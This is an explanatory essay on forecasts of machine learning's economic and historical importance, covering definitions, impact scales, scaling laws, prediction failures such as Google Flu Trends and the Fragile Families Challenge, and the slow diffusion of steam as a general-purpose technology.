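# Long-run forecasts of machine learning's importance in the twenty-first century

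## What is being forecast and how importance is measured

Machine learning refers to computing methods that fit a predictive rule to data, whereas older software follows rules that people wrote by hand. Spam filters, face recognition and chatbots all use machine learning. Many economists, computer scientists and company heads have forecast that it will be one of the major developments of the twenty-first century. Others expect its effects to be ordinary, and some doubt that anyone can forecast that far ahead. People on all sides often mean different things by "machine learning" and "major", so both terms need to be defined before evidence can count for or against the forecast.

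### What machine learning is

Suppose an estate agent wants to predict the sale price of a house from three past sales: 50 square metres for $150,000, 100 square metres for $260,000 and 150 square metres for $340,000. The agent assumes that the price is a fixed sum plus an amount per square metre, but doesn't know either number. A first guess of no fixed sum and $2,500 per square metre misses the three prices by $25,000, $10,000 and $35,000. A computer can then adjust the two numbers repeatedly to reduce the total of the squared misses. It arrives at a fixed sum of $60,000 plus $1,900 per square metre, numbers calculated from the sales rather than entered by a programmer. These miss by $5,000, $10,000 and $5,000. By this rule, a house of 120 square metres should sell for about $288,000.

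The method needs only data, a model (the form of the rule, with adjustable numbers called parameters), a measure of error, and computation to reduce the error. A serious version would use thousands of sales and dozens of facts about each house. The agent would also set aside some sales to test the rule, because a flexible enough rule can match every past sale perfectly and still do badly on the next house.

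Image recognition works the same way on a larger scale. The data are photographs with labels such as "bird" or "lemon", and each photograph is entered as a long list of numbers for the brightness and colour of its pixels. The model is usually a deep neural network, which is many layers of simple adjustable calculations, with millions of parameters or more instead of the estate agent's two. The error is large when the network assigns a low probability to the right label. The computer works out which way to change each parameter to lower the error, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats the process with the next batch of photographs.

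A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is first trained on text to predict the next word or fragment of a word from the ones before it. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answer. Developers then usually train the model further on scores that people or automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs, give to its answers. The same kind of nudging makes high-scoring answers more likely. The phrase "fit to data" describes this stage a little loosely, but language models still meet the definition because their behaviour comes from examples and scores rather than from rules that a programmer wrote.

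If researchers replaced today's neural networks in 2045 with something that needed a thousandth of the data, the successor would still count as machine learning as long as it learned its rule from data. Deep networks have already overtaken older learning methods in vision and speech, and the field kept its name. A system of purely hand-written logic would not count. Neither would a computer simulation of a scanned human brain, because its builders would be copying a finished structure rather than fitting one to data. Hybrids, such as a program that pairs a learned component with a hand-written proof checker, are harder to classify. A rough test is whether the system can still do its job without the learned part.

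This breadth makes the forecast much safer than one about language models. Someone who expects language models to stall can still accept it, unless they expect every other way of learning from data to stall too. But people were fitting lines to data long before there were computers, and a forecast that "learning from data will matter" could come true because of spreadsheets alone. The definition does little to exclude such cases, so the measure of importance has to exclude them.

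### Three different claims

People often conflate three claims about machine learning that need quite different evidence. The first is that it will be one of the century's major developments, the second is that it will be the most important one, and the third is that it will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work.

Machine learning would count as a major development if many industries used it, with large and lasting effects on output, health or science, even without human-like machines. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?*, expected it to transform numerous occupations and industries, though they said AGI was far off. They had crowd workers score 2,069 work activities for how well machine learning suited them, then mapped the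 scores onto 964 American occupations. Most occupations had some suitable tasks, but few, if any, had only suitable tasks. The scores covered only technical feasibility, not cost, law or habit. They also predate ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and the other chatbots built on large language models. The study is therefore decent evidence that the methods could spread widely, but not of how large the effect would be.

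The claim that machine learning will be the *most* important development of the century is a ranking, so it needs evidence about biotechnology, energy, war, and inventions that nobody has made yet, as well as data on machine learning. The claim could be true even if machine learning had only modest effects, as long as every other development had smaller ones. In Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays, the writer and grantmaker Holden Karnofsky argues that this century could be the most important one ever for humanity, chiefly because advanced AI might set off explosive growth and scientific advance. This bolder claim ranks the century against all other centuries rather than ranking developments within it.

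AGI is defined by capability, and the evidence for it would come from testing machines against people. Definitions can set a very high bar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for its panel of forecasters as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

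AI could have a large effect on the century without AGI, and the reverse is also possible. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that AI could speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did without being general. His example is a system that can read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments to test them, but is mediocre at everything else. AGI that arrived in 2095, for example, would have only five years to change the century, and high costs or restrictive laws could limit the effect of an earlier arrival. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, traced the disagreement in experts' economic forecasts mainly to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less to different beliefs about the pace of AI progress.

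### Ranking technologies by impact

The writer Nate Silver proposed a Technological Richter Scale in his book *On the Edge*, modelled on the one for earthquakes. It has ten levels, each with ten times the impact of the one below, and inventions become about ten times rarer with each level. The bottom half covers small things, from a half-formed thought in the shower at level 1 to a product that leads its category, such as a popular flavour of crisps, at level 5. Only the upper levels matter for a forecast about a century. The examples below are Silver's, except for the rise of humans, which the Forecasting Research Institute uses to illustrate level 10.

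| Level | Technology of the ... | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | year | Post-it notes (low 6), the video recorder (high 6) |
| 7 | decade | credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | century | automobiles, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | millennium | fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | epoch | the rise of humans; AI taking over humanity's dominant position |

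"One of the major developments of the century" translates fairly well as level 8 or above on Silver's scale. More than one technology per century can reach level 8, which Silver reserves for candidates for technology of the century. The automobile and electricity, which both transformed the twentieth century, share that level.

Silver's scale has no measurable quantity behind it like the energy an earthquake releases, so placing a technology on it is a matter of judgement. In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, the blogger thezvi objects that Silver puts the blockchain in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6, and the readers he polled sided heavily with the microwave. He also thinks credit cards could plausibly be an 8, which is one level, or a factor of ten, above Silver's placing. When people differ by a factor of ten over a technology that has been in use for decades, a forecast of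 level 8 rather than level 9 for the year 2100 can only be loose.

Whenever opinion is spread across levels of the scale, the average level understates the expected impact, because each level has ten times the impact of the one below it. For example, a forecaster who gives even odds to level 7 and level 9 has an average level of 8, but the expected impact is about five times that of level 8.

### General-purpose technologies

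Economists more often ask whether something is a general-purpose technology (abbreviated GPT, but unrelated to the language models of that name). Brynjolfsson and colleagues take their criteria from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg: the technology becomes pervasive, improves over time, and prompts complementary inventions in the industries that use it. For example, a bank might buy the house-price predictor to save on surveyors, which is ordinary use, and then devise a new kind of mortgage that it can approve in a minute because a valuation now takes a second. The new mortgage would be a complementary invention.

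These criteria are more concrete than a Richter level, but they have no thresholds and do not measure size. They also make it hard to rule a technology out early on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought machine learning already qualified as a general-purpose technology in 2018, while admitting that its economic effects so far were small relative to its potential. They attributed this to the years or decades that firms need to reorganize their work around a new technology, as they did with electricity. They may well be right, but if general-purpose technologies have small effects at first, then small early effects cannot show whether a technology is one of them or will prove a disappointment.

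### Additions to growth

Yearly economic growth gives an actual number, and small differences in it compound. Take a baseline of 2% a year over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100:

- At 2.0%, output grows to 1.02^74 ≈ 4.33 times its starting level.
- At 2.1%, it grows to 1.021^74 ≈ 4.65 times, about 7.5% more than the baseline.
- At 3.0%, it grows to 1.03^74 ≈ 8.91 times, about 2.06 times the baseline.

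Another way to measure the gap is by how long the baseline economy would take to catch up. An extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would make the world as rich in 2100 as it would otherwise have been in late 2103, and an extra full point would make it as rich as it would otherwise have been in 2136. It is hard to call a gain of less than four years over three-quarters of a century a major development, but a gain of thirty-six years is much easier to call one.

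The effect on output depends heavily on when extra growth starts and how long it lasts. An extra percentage point of annual growth that begins only in 2060 leaves output in 2100 about 1.48 times the baseline, compared with 2.06 times if it lasts the whole period. An extra point that lasts just ten years leaves output permanently about 10% higher, which is more than an extra tenth of a point would add over the whole period. The most extreme scenario is explosive growth of roughly 30% a year, which is possible in some economic models under strong assumptions about automation. At that rate, the economy would grow as much in under six years as it does in 74 years under the baseline.

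Machine learning's effect on output has to be measured against a world without it, which nobody will ever observe. Past growth of 2% already includes the effect of earlier waves of technology. If those are running out, machine learning might only keep growth at 2% when it would otherwise have fallen to 1%. Growth would then not accelerate, even though output in 2100 would be double what it would have been without machine learning. Growth statistics also miss some kinds of importance. Silver, for example, puts nuclear weapons at level 9 because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity, not because of their effect on output.

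### "Transformative" AI

The most demanding yardstick in common use comes from Karnofsky's 2016 explanation of why the grantmaker Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a priority. He calls AI transformative if it brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. That is about level 9 on the Richter scale. Silver places agriculture at that level, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which reports the forecasting panel's first surveys, also places the Industrial Revolution there.

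Since this leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version. AI would qualify in any of these cases:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that drives such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- It was itself the main driver of such a transition, through surveillance or autonomous weapons, for instance.

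This wording has caused problems ever since. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 comparison of definitions of transformative AI, finds it far from obvious what would count as change "comparable to the industrial revolution". Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, later used a looser phrase, AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", and focused on systems that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress.

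"Transformative AI" can also refer to AI's effects or to its abilities. In *Transformative AI*, plex, Yaakov T and Worley explain that the term refers to what AI does to the world, whereas AGI refers to what the AI can do. This is true of the short definition, but two of the three cases in the detailed version are about what systems are *capable* of. A laboratory could therefore build transformative AI in that sense years before the economy changed, or without the economy changing much. A forecast date for "transformative AI" may be when such a system is built or when AI transforms the world, so it is worth checking which.

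### Who holds which position

The largest claims come from people who run AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that the change would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and maybe ten times faster. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* collects several such statements. In Cold Takes in 2021, Karnofsky gave transformative AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and about a two-in-three chance by 2100. thezvi thinks GPT-5-class models are enough to reach level 8, given time and lower costs, and that any substantial advance beyond them leads to level 9 or 10. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are more moderate and consider level 8 the most likely outcome by 2040. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are among the economists who see AI as a general-purpose technology that will reorganise jobs more than it replaces them. The computer scientists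 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology" and expect it to spread slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view.

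## Arguments from how learning from data works

Part of the case for machine learning's importance rests on how the method works, so it doesn't depend on measured economic effects. People can apply the same method to house prices, photographs and speech without writing new rules for each. Data and computation have also become far cheaper over the decades, while the experts who would otherwise write the rules have not. But the mathematics of learning also gives reasons for doubt, because it implies that no amount of data or computation can remove all error.

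### One method, many tasks

In *Prologue to The Master Algorithm*, Domingos lists jobs that learned rules already do in an ordinary day, such as choosing search results, filtering spam, adjusting a printing press and approving home loans. He writes that researchers invent hundreds of learning algorithms a year, all based on the same few ideas. Each of the main families works well on some problems and badly on others, and he hopes someone will invent a single "master algorithm" that works on all of them. Machine learning could spread across the economy without one, since a handful of reusable methods would be enough.

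Hand-written rules are much harder to extend than systems that learn from data. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, three researchers at Google, point out that an informal grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages and is still incomplete. Project Halo, which turned a chemistry textbook into a form that a computer could reason with, cost $10,000 a page. At that price, encoding the trillion pages then on the web would cost $10^16, roughly a hundred times the world's yearly output. Encoding even a thousandth of them would cost $10 trillion.

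Google's trillion-word collection of web text, released in 2006, needed no careful annotation. It was full of misspellings and broken sentences, but it was a million times larger than the annotated collection researchers had used before, and Halevy and colleagues thought its size more than made up for the errors. They also describe a program that removes an unwanted car or person from a photograph and fills the gap with pieces of other photographs. With the same algorithm, the program did badly when it had thousands of photographs to draw on and quite well when it had millions.

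"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009) attributes the early success of speech recognition and machine translation to the huge numbers of worked examples that people produce by transcribing and translating every day. This explanation suggests that the approach will struggle with tasks nobody does routinely, since they leave no such record. The paper's argument for simple models has held up less well than its argument for large amounts of data. The translation systems of 2009 were mostly large tables of memorised phrases, and much more complex deep neural networks have since replaced them.

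Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over seventy years of AI research, methods that could use more computation ended up beating methods with human knowledge built in, because computation kept getting cheaper. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he writes, building in knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and search or learning on a larger scale won. For example, in a speech recognition competition that the American defence agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, entries that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation.

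The pattern is real, but Sutton chose his four cases knowing which methods had succeeded. One case barely involves learning. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, as Sutton notes, so it is evidence for computation more than for machine learning. Vision networks also kept a little human insight in the form of convolution, which applies the same small detector across an image. The lesson holds only as long as computation keeps getting cheaper.

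### Cheap prediction

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb make the case in terms of prices. They treat machine learning as a fall in the cost of prediction, which they define as using the information one has to fill in information one lacks. When something gets cheaper, people use more of it, including for tasks where they never used it before. After computers made arithmetic cheap, photography eventually changed from a chemical process to an arithmetical one. Similarly, driving wasn't treated as a prediction problem until engineers recast it as predicting what a human driver would do.

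Cheaper prediction also raises the value of whatever people need alongside it, including data and judgement, which here means deciding how much each outcome matters. Suppose a bank loses $500 when it lets a fraudulent card payment through, and $20 in complaints and lost business when it blocks an honest customer. If p is the probability of fraud, the bank should block the payment when 500p is greater than 20(1 − p), or when p is above about 3.8%. A model can estimate p for every payment at almost no cost. Someone still has to decide on the $500 and the $20, and the bank now applies those two numbers to millions of payments instead of the few that a clerk had time to check.

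This is a good explanation of how one technology could reach industries with little in common, but it includes no estimate of the size of the effect. A large fall in the price of prediction might change little where data or judgement is scarce. The argument also depends on a very wide sense of "prediction", which includes naming the animal in a photograph. Narayanan and Salganik (2020), in *Limits to prediction*, a guide for their students at Princeton, reserve the word for future events. Success at tasks like naming the animal is poor evidence that a machine can foresee anything.

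### Why errors stop falling

For a rule like the estate agent's, there is an exact account of where the errors come from. Write the price of a house as y = f(x) + ε. Here x is what the agent knows about the house (its floor area), f(x) is the average price of all houses with that floor area, and ε (epsilon) is the amount by which this particular house differs from the average. Let g(x) be the price that the learned rule gives. The rule depends on which past sales the agent happened to have, so imagine the agent repeating the exercise with many different sets of sales, and let m(x) be the average of all the resulting predictions. The miss on a new house is then

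y − g(x) = ε + [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − g(x)].

Now square both sides and average over new houses of that size and over sets of past sales. The cross terms disappear, because ε averages zero and has nothing to do with the past sales, and the last bracket averages zero too. That leaves

expected squared error = σ² + [f(x) − m(x)]² + average of [g(x) − m(x)]²,

where σ² (sigma squared) is the average of ε². Statisticians call the terms noise, squared bias and variance. Bias comes from a model of the wrong shape, such as a straight line where the true relationship curves. Variance comes from having learned from one limited set of sales rather than another.

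Suppose that houses of 120 square metres sell for $290,000 on average, with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of $20,000. The rule's predictions average $284,000 over many sets of sales, with a standard deviation of $8,000. In thousands of dollars, the expected squared error is 20² + 6² + 8² = 400 + 36 + 64 = 500, so a typical miss is the square root of that, about $22,400. Unlimited data would remove the variance and reduce the typical miss to about $20,900. A perfect model would also remove the bias, leaving a typical miss of $20,000 that could not be reduced further.

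However, how much variation counts as noise depends on what the agent records. If the state of the kitchen accounts for half of σ², recording it would lower the error floor from $20,000 to about $14,100, which no number of extra sales could do. An error that persists despite more data may therefore come from randomness in the world or from relevant facts that nobody recorded.

Language models have a similar floor. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at the company DeepMind and fitted a formula to their errors. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law:

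L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, or average error, on new text. For each token (a word or fragment of a word), the error is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. A, B, a and b are positive constants that the researchers estimated from their results, and larger exponents a and b mean that the loss falls faster as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text. It corresponds to noise, since even a perfect model can't predict with certainty whether a stranger is about to write "big" or "large". The terms with N and D are roughly like bias and variance, respectively.

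The estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. In the table below, the first row gives the size and training data of Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind built based on these results. The second row multiplies both by ten. The last column converts the loss L into a typical probability for the right token, e^(−L).

| Parameters N | Tokens D | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss L | Probability of the right token |
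|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 | 16.3% |
| infinite | infinite | 0 | 0 | 1.69 | 18.5% |

Training computation grows roughly with N times D, so the second row takes about a hundred times as much as the first. The increase halves the part of the loss above the floor, from about 0.247 to 0.124. Halving it again would take roughly another hundredfold increase.

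Nobody can observe E directly, so its value comes from extrapolation. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper, refitted the formula and got about 1.82 for E. That is slightly above the loss that the original formula gives for the second row. The evidence that a floor exists is much stronger than the evidence for its exact value, which would be different for another kind of text.

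Both formulas also assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data. Neither has a term for the world changing.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, argued in "The End of Theory" that scientists with enough data could do without theories and rely on correlations. Google Flu Trends, which Google launched the same year, became a famous test of the idea. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published figures on visits to American doctors for flu-like illness a week or two late, and Google's researchers hoped to fill the gap using people's Google searches.

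Ginsberg and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, compared 50 million common searches with past CDC flu figures and chose the 45 that together tracked those figures best, without using any theory of how flu spreads. They then tested the resulting model on figures from 2007–08 that they had held back. Across nine regions, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell in exact proportion.

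The success didn't last. Lazer and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that Flu Trends had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Projecting the CDC's delayed figures forward gave an average error of 0.31, compared with 0.49 for Flu Trends. One problem was that the developers had searched through 50 million candidate search terms to match only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to fit by chance or because they were seasonal. The developers had already needed to remove searches about high-school basketball, which is also played in winter. Google also kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting searches to users, and this altered the link between searching and being ill. A change like this, which makes new cases differ from the data a model learned from, is called distribution shift.

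Lazer and colleagues also found that combining Flu Trends with the delayed CDC figures cut the error to 0.23, lower than with either alone. The searches did contain information about flu, but they were most useful alongside a slower measurement that epidemiologists had designed for the purpose. Flu Trends was a simple formula that Google rarely updated, so it is a poor guide to what modern machine learning can do. It is much better evidence against Anderson's claim, because the dataset was enormous and the correlation was very strong until it failed.

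### The Fragile Families Challenge

Machine learning also did badly in a contest where the training and test cases came from the same study, so distribution shift can't explain the poor results. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, report on the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families. The data covered 4,242 families who had a child in a large city around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the parents and later the child, tested the child and visited the home, which gave 12,942 variables per family from birth to age nine. The teams also saw the outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes were the child's school grades and grit (a measure of perseverance), and whether the household had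 faced material hardship or eviction, or the main caregiver had lost a job or joined job training.

The organisers scored the predictions with R-squared, which is 1 minus the squared error of the predictions divided by the squared error from guessing the average every time. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than guessing the average score 0. Salganik and colleagues found that the best scores on families the teams had never seen were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades. For grit, eviction, layoff and job training, the best scores were between 0.03 and 0.06. R-squared compares squared errors, which makes the improvement over guessing look larger than it is. At 0.19, the typical error is only 10% smaller than if the team had guessed the average for every child.

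An ordinary regression on four variables picked by an expert came close to the winning entries and beat many of the others. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, her education and her marital status at the birth, plus the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the truth, so another algorithm of the same sort probably wouldn't have helped much.

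It is less clear what would have helped. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, thought that either luck matters a great deal in people's lives or social scientists are missing important variables (Princeton University, 2020). *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) mentions another possibility, that surveys of this size are too small for machine learning. In terms of the house-price example, McLanahan's explanations are both about noise, but a better questionnaire could remove only the noise from missing variables. If the survey was too small, the problem was variance, which surveying more families would reduce.

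Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues went back to 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). An earlier version, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), describes 114 interviews with 73 people, in which the team looked for sources of both irreducible error and learning error. Some missing variables are easy to identify once someone looks. Narayanan and Salganik give the example of eviction, which depends partly on how aggressive the landlord is, but a study of families records only the tenants. Other causes, such as an accident or a lottery win, happen after the researchers collect their data.

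*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the six outcomes were an unlucky choice by testing 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R-squared was 0.03. The chosen models beat a regression on a single variable by a median of 0.01, and did worse than it for 31% of outcomes. A few outcomes were fairly predictable, such as the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53), but a regression on one variable did just as well for income, and two variables, the child's sex and height percentile at age nine, were enough for height. These are preliminary results on half the sample, from standard methods rather than the newest ones.

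Cantrell and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Sivak and colleagues that helps to separate the explanations. A small survey predicted who would have or adopt a child better than a far larger government register did, largely because the survey had asked people about their intentions. As with the kitchen column, one well-chosen question improved prediction more than a much larger number of people did.

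### Prediction and causation

Even an excellent prediction may not help someone decide what to do. The estate agent's rule adds $1,900 per square metre, but a 20-square-metre extension might not add $38,000 to a house's price. Large houses may be mostly in expensive districts, in which case the $1,900 includes some of the value of the district. The agent can still use the rule to estimate the price of a house as it stands. But a builder needs to know what the same house would sell for if it were enlarged, and past sales alone don't show that.

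Mistakes of this kind can be dangerous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The prediction matched the data because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care had saved lives. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied that care to patients who needed it.

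Narayanan and Salganik make a similar point about American courts, which use risk scores to help decide whether to jail defendants before trial because they might not turn up. Many people who miss a court date have an ordinary reason, such as having to look after a child. A court that only predicts absences jails some of these people, when it might have offered childcare if it had asked about the cause. More broadly, Malik (2020), in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, argues that models built for prediction are unreliable guides to how the underlying system works, and are easily disrupted when people react to them. He regards this as a problem with using machine learning on its own. Randomised trials and causal analysis can supply much of what is missing, but they take time and money even when prediction is inexpensive.

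In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor combined these arguments into a case against software that predicts how an individual's life will turn out and decides that person's treatment accordingly. They argue that its predictions are inaccurate because lives depend on chance events and on things that no dataset records. Complicated models predict little better than simple ones, and a forecast of failure doesn't show what would prevent it. People also change their behaviour once they know what the software rewards.

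This case is strong for jail, child protection or hiring, where a wrong prediction does a person serious harm. It is weaker where mistakes do little harm. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people click on an advertisement, and a model can pick out a tenth of the audience who click three times as often. Its R-squared would be below 0.001, far lower than the winning teams' scores on the Fragile Families data, but it would still triple the return on each advertisement shown to that group. A model's low accuracy also has to be compared with the accuracy of the alternative, which is often a tired official's guess.

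### What language models add

Language models get most of their training from predicting text, yet people use them to translate, summarise, answer questions and write programs. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) gave the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 a description of a task and a few examples as part of its input. It did fairly well on many tasks with no further training, although specialised systems still beat it on plenty of them. Predicting text can teach a model other tasks. For example, text on the web includes English sentences followed by their French versions, and a model can't predict the French well without something that works like translation.

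The limits on forecasting people's lives may not limit the importance of machine learning as a whole. Narayanan and Salganik offer a reason. Noise builds up as events unfold, so it is hard to predict how a nine-year-old will be doing at fifteen. Identifying the animal in a photograph is easier because the picture already contains the evidence. Much paid work is more like identifying the animal. A programmer looking for a bug, for example, is looking for something already in the program. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this distinction and criticize predictive software more harshly than systems that generate text and images. Forecasting has also worked much better for some physical systems, such as the weather, than for people's lives.

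The reply defeats an objection, but it doesn't show that the effects will be large. Large effects would require language models to keep improving at a worthwhile cost, and the scaling law looks discouraging. Using a hundred times as much computation raises the typical probability a model assigns to the right token from 14.4% to 16.3%. In *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) points out how poor these returns are compared with the rapid progress people have seen in the models.

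Sinha and colleagues (2025) give a partial answer in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The number of steps it can complete half of the time is then ln(0.5)/ln(p). That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9%, so an improvement of less than one percentage point lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. In their experiments, larger models completed many more steps, even when smaller ones could do each step perfectly in isolation. Real models departed from the formula by making more mistakes once their earlier mistakes were in their context, though models that reason before answering largely avoided this.

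The later stage of training, in which models learn from scores on their answers, also seems to have limits. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study it and found that performance rose along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it sooner. Better methods could therefore bring further progress after a given method stops improving, but nobody can predict the ceiling of the next decade's methods from this decade's curves.

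Scaling has helped least with predicting people's lives, the problem that the 160 teams failed to solve. Cantrell and colleagues say that larger samples can improve these predictions, but with diminishing returns. They think models pretrained on many different tables of data might do better than the methods they tried, but consider the size of any gain an open question.

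## Comparison with steam, electricity and computing

The theory of learning from data doesn't predict how large machine learning's effects on the economy will be or when they will come, so economists usually estimate both from the history of steam, electricity and computers. All three took decades to raise productivity by much. Optimists about machine learning conclude that everyone should be patient, but small early effects would be just as consistent with machine learning never raising productivity by much.

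### Why the start can be slow

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, gave what became the standard explanation, and published the final version in 1995. In their model, one industry makes a core technology, such as electric motors or computer chips. Many other industries buy it and develop their own products and methods around it. Each user industry picks the level of its own technology, T, that makes its net gain as large as possible:

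net gain = B(w, z, T) − C(T)

Here w is the price of the core technology, z is its quality, B is the benefit to the user industry, and C is the cost of the research needed to reach T. The model depends on an assumption about how z and T interact:

∂²B/∂z∂T > 0

An industry that uses a core technology gains more from its own improvements when that technology is better. For example, the ability to approve a mortgage in a minute is worth little to a bank if automatic valuations are often wrong by $35,000, and much more if they are usually within $10,000.

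Improvements in the core technology and in the industries that use it reinforce each other. When the makers improve the technology, more of those industries' own research becomes worth paying for. As their products improve, they buy more of the technology, and industries that previously had no use for it start buying it too. Sales to this larger market then pay for the makers' next round of research.

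A made-up example shows how slowly the loop can start. Twelve industries might use a new motor. Its makers can afford a quality of 10 with no customers, plus 5 for every industry that used the motor in the previous round. One industry needs a quality of at least 10, one needs 15, two need 20, four need 30, and four need 50.

| Round | Quality of the motor | Industries using it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
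| 2 | 15 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 4 |
| 4 | 30 | 8 |
| 5 | 50 | 12 |

If each round takes five years, only two industries use the motor after ten years, but all twelve do after twenty-five. If the second industry needed a quality of 16 instead of 15, the motor would never spread beyond the first industry. Even then, if all twelve committed to the motor together, their purchases would pay for a quality of 70, more than any of them needs.

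Even once the loop starts, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect "too little, too late" innovation, because each side pays for its own research while others get part of the benefit. A large early customer can help, and they suggest that the American military may have played this role for electronics in the 1950s and 1960s by paying for components well beyond what was then possible and sharing the risk. Reliable information also helps, since a computer maker can begin designing around a future chip if it knows roughly what the chip will do.

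Helpman and Trajtenberg, in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, applied the idea to a whole economy. In their model, output grows slowly or even falls while people invest in the complementary inputs a new technology needs, and growth picks up once enough of these exist.

These models make a slow start unsurprising, but they assume the complementarity rather than show that any given technology has it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg proposed an equation for measuring its strength from research spending, but left estimating it for later. In the example, the first round is the same for the motor that stalls and the one that spreads to every industry.

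### Steam

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. His method, growth accounting, adds the gain from giving workers more engines and railways to the gain from steam becoming cheaper to use. For example, a steam horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, after adjusting for inflation. British industry had about 9.7 million steam horsepower by 1910, so the fall in cost saved about £38 million a year, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over the forty years, that is about 0.05% a year.

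The middle column below gives his totals for steam engines and railways together. The last column compounds them over each period.

| Period | Steam's contribution per year | Added to output per worker over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 1800–30 | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| 1830–50 | 0.20% | 4.1% |
| 1850–70 | 0.38% | 7.9% |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21% | 8.8% |

Steam contributed very little to growth during the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution. In 1830 British industry still got as much power from water as from steam, 160,000 horsepower each. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places. Higher steam pressure saved coal but needed stronger boilers, which textile mills could afford only from the 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power. Crafts first put the lag between Watt's engine and its main effect at about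 eighty years, but the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's engine. The two estimates fall roughly at the beginning and end of steam's best period in the table.

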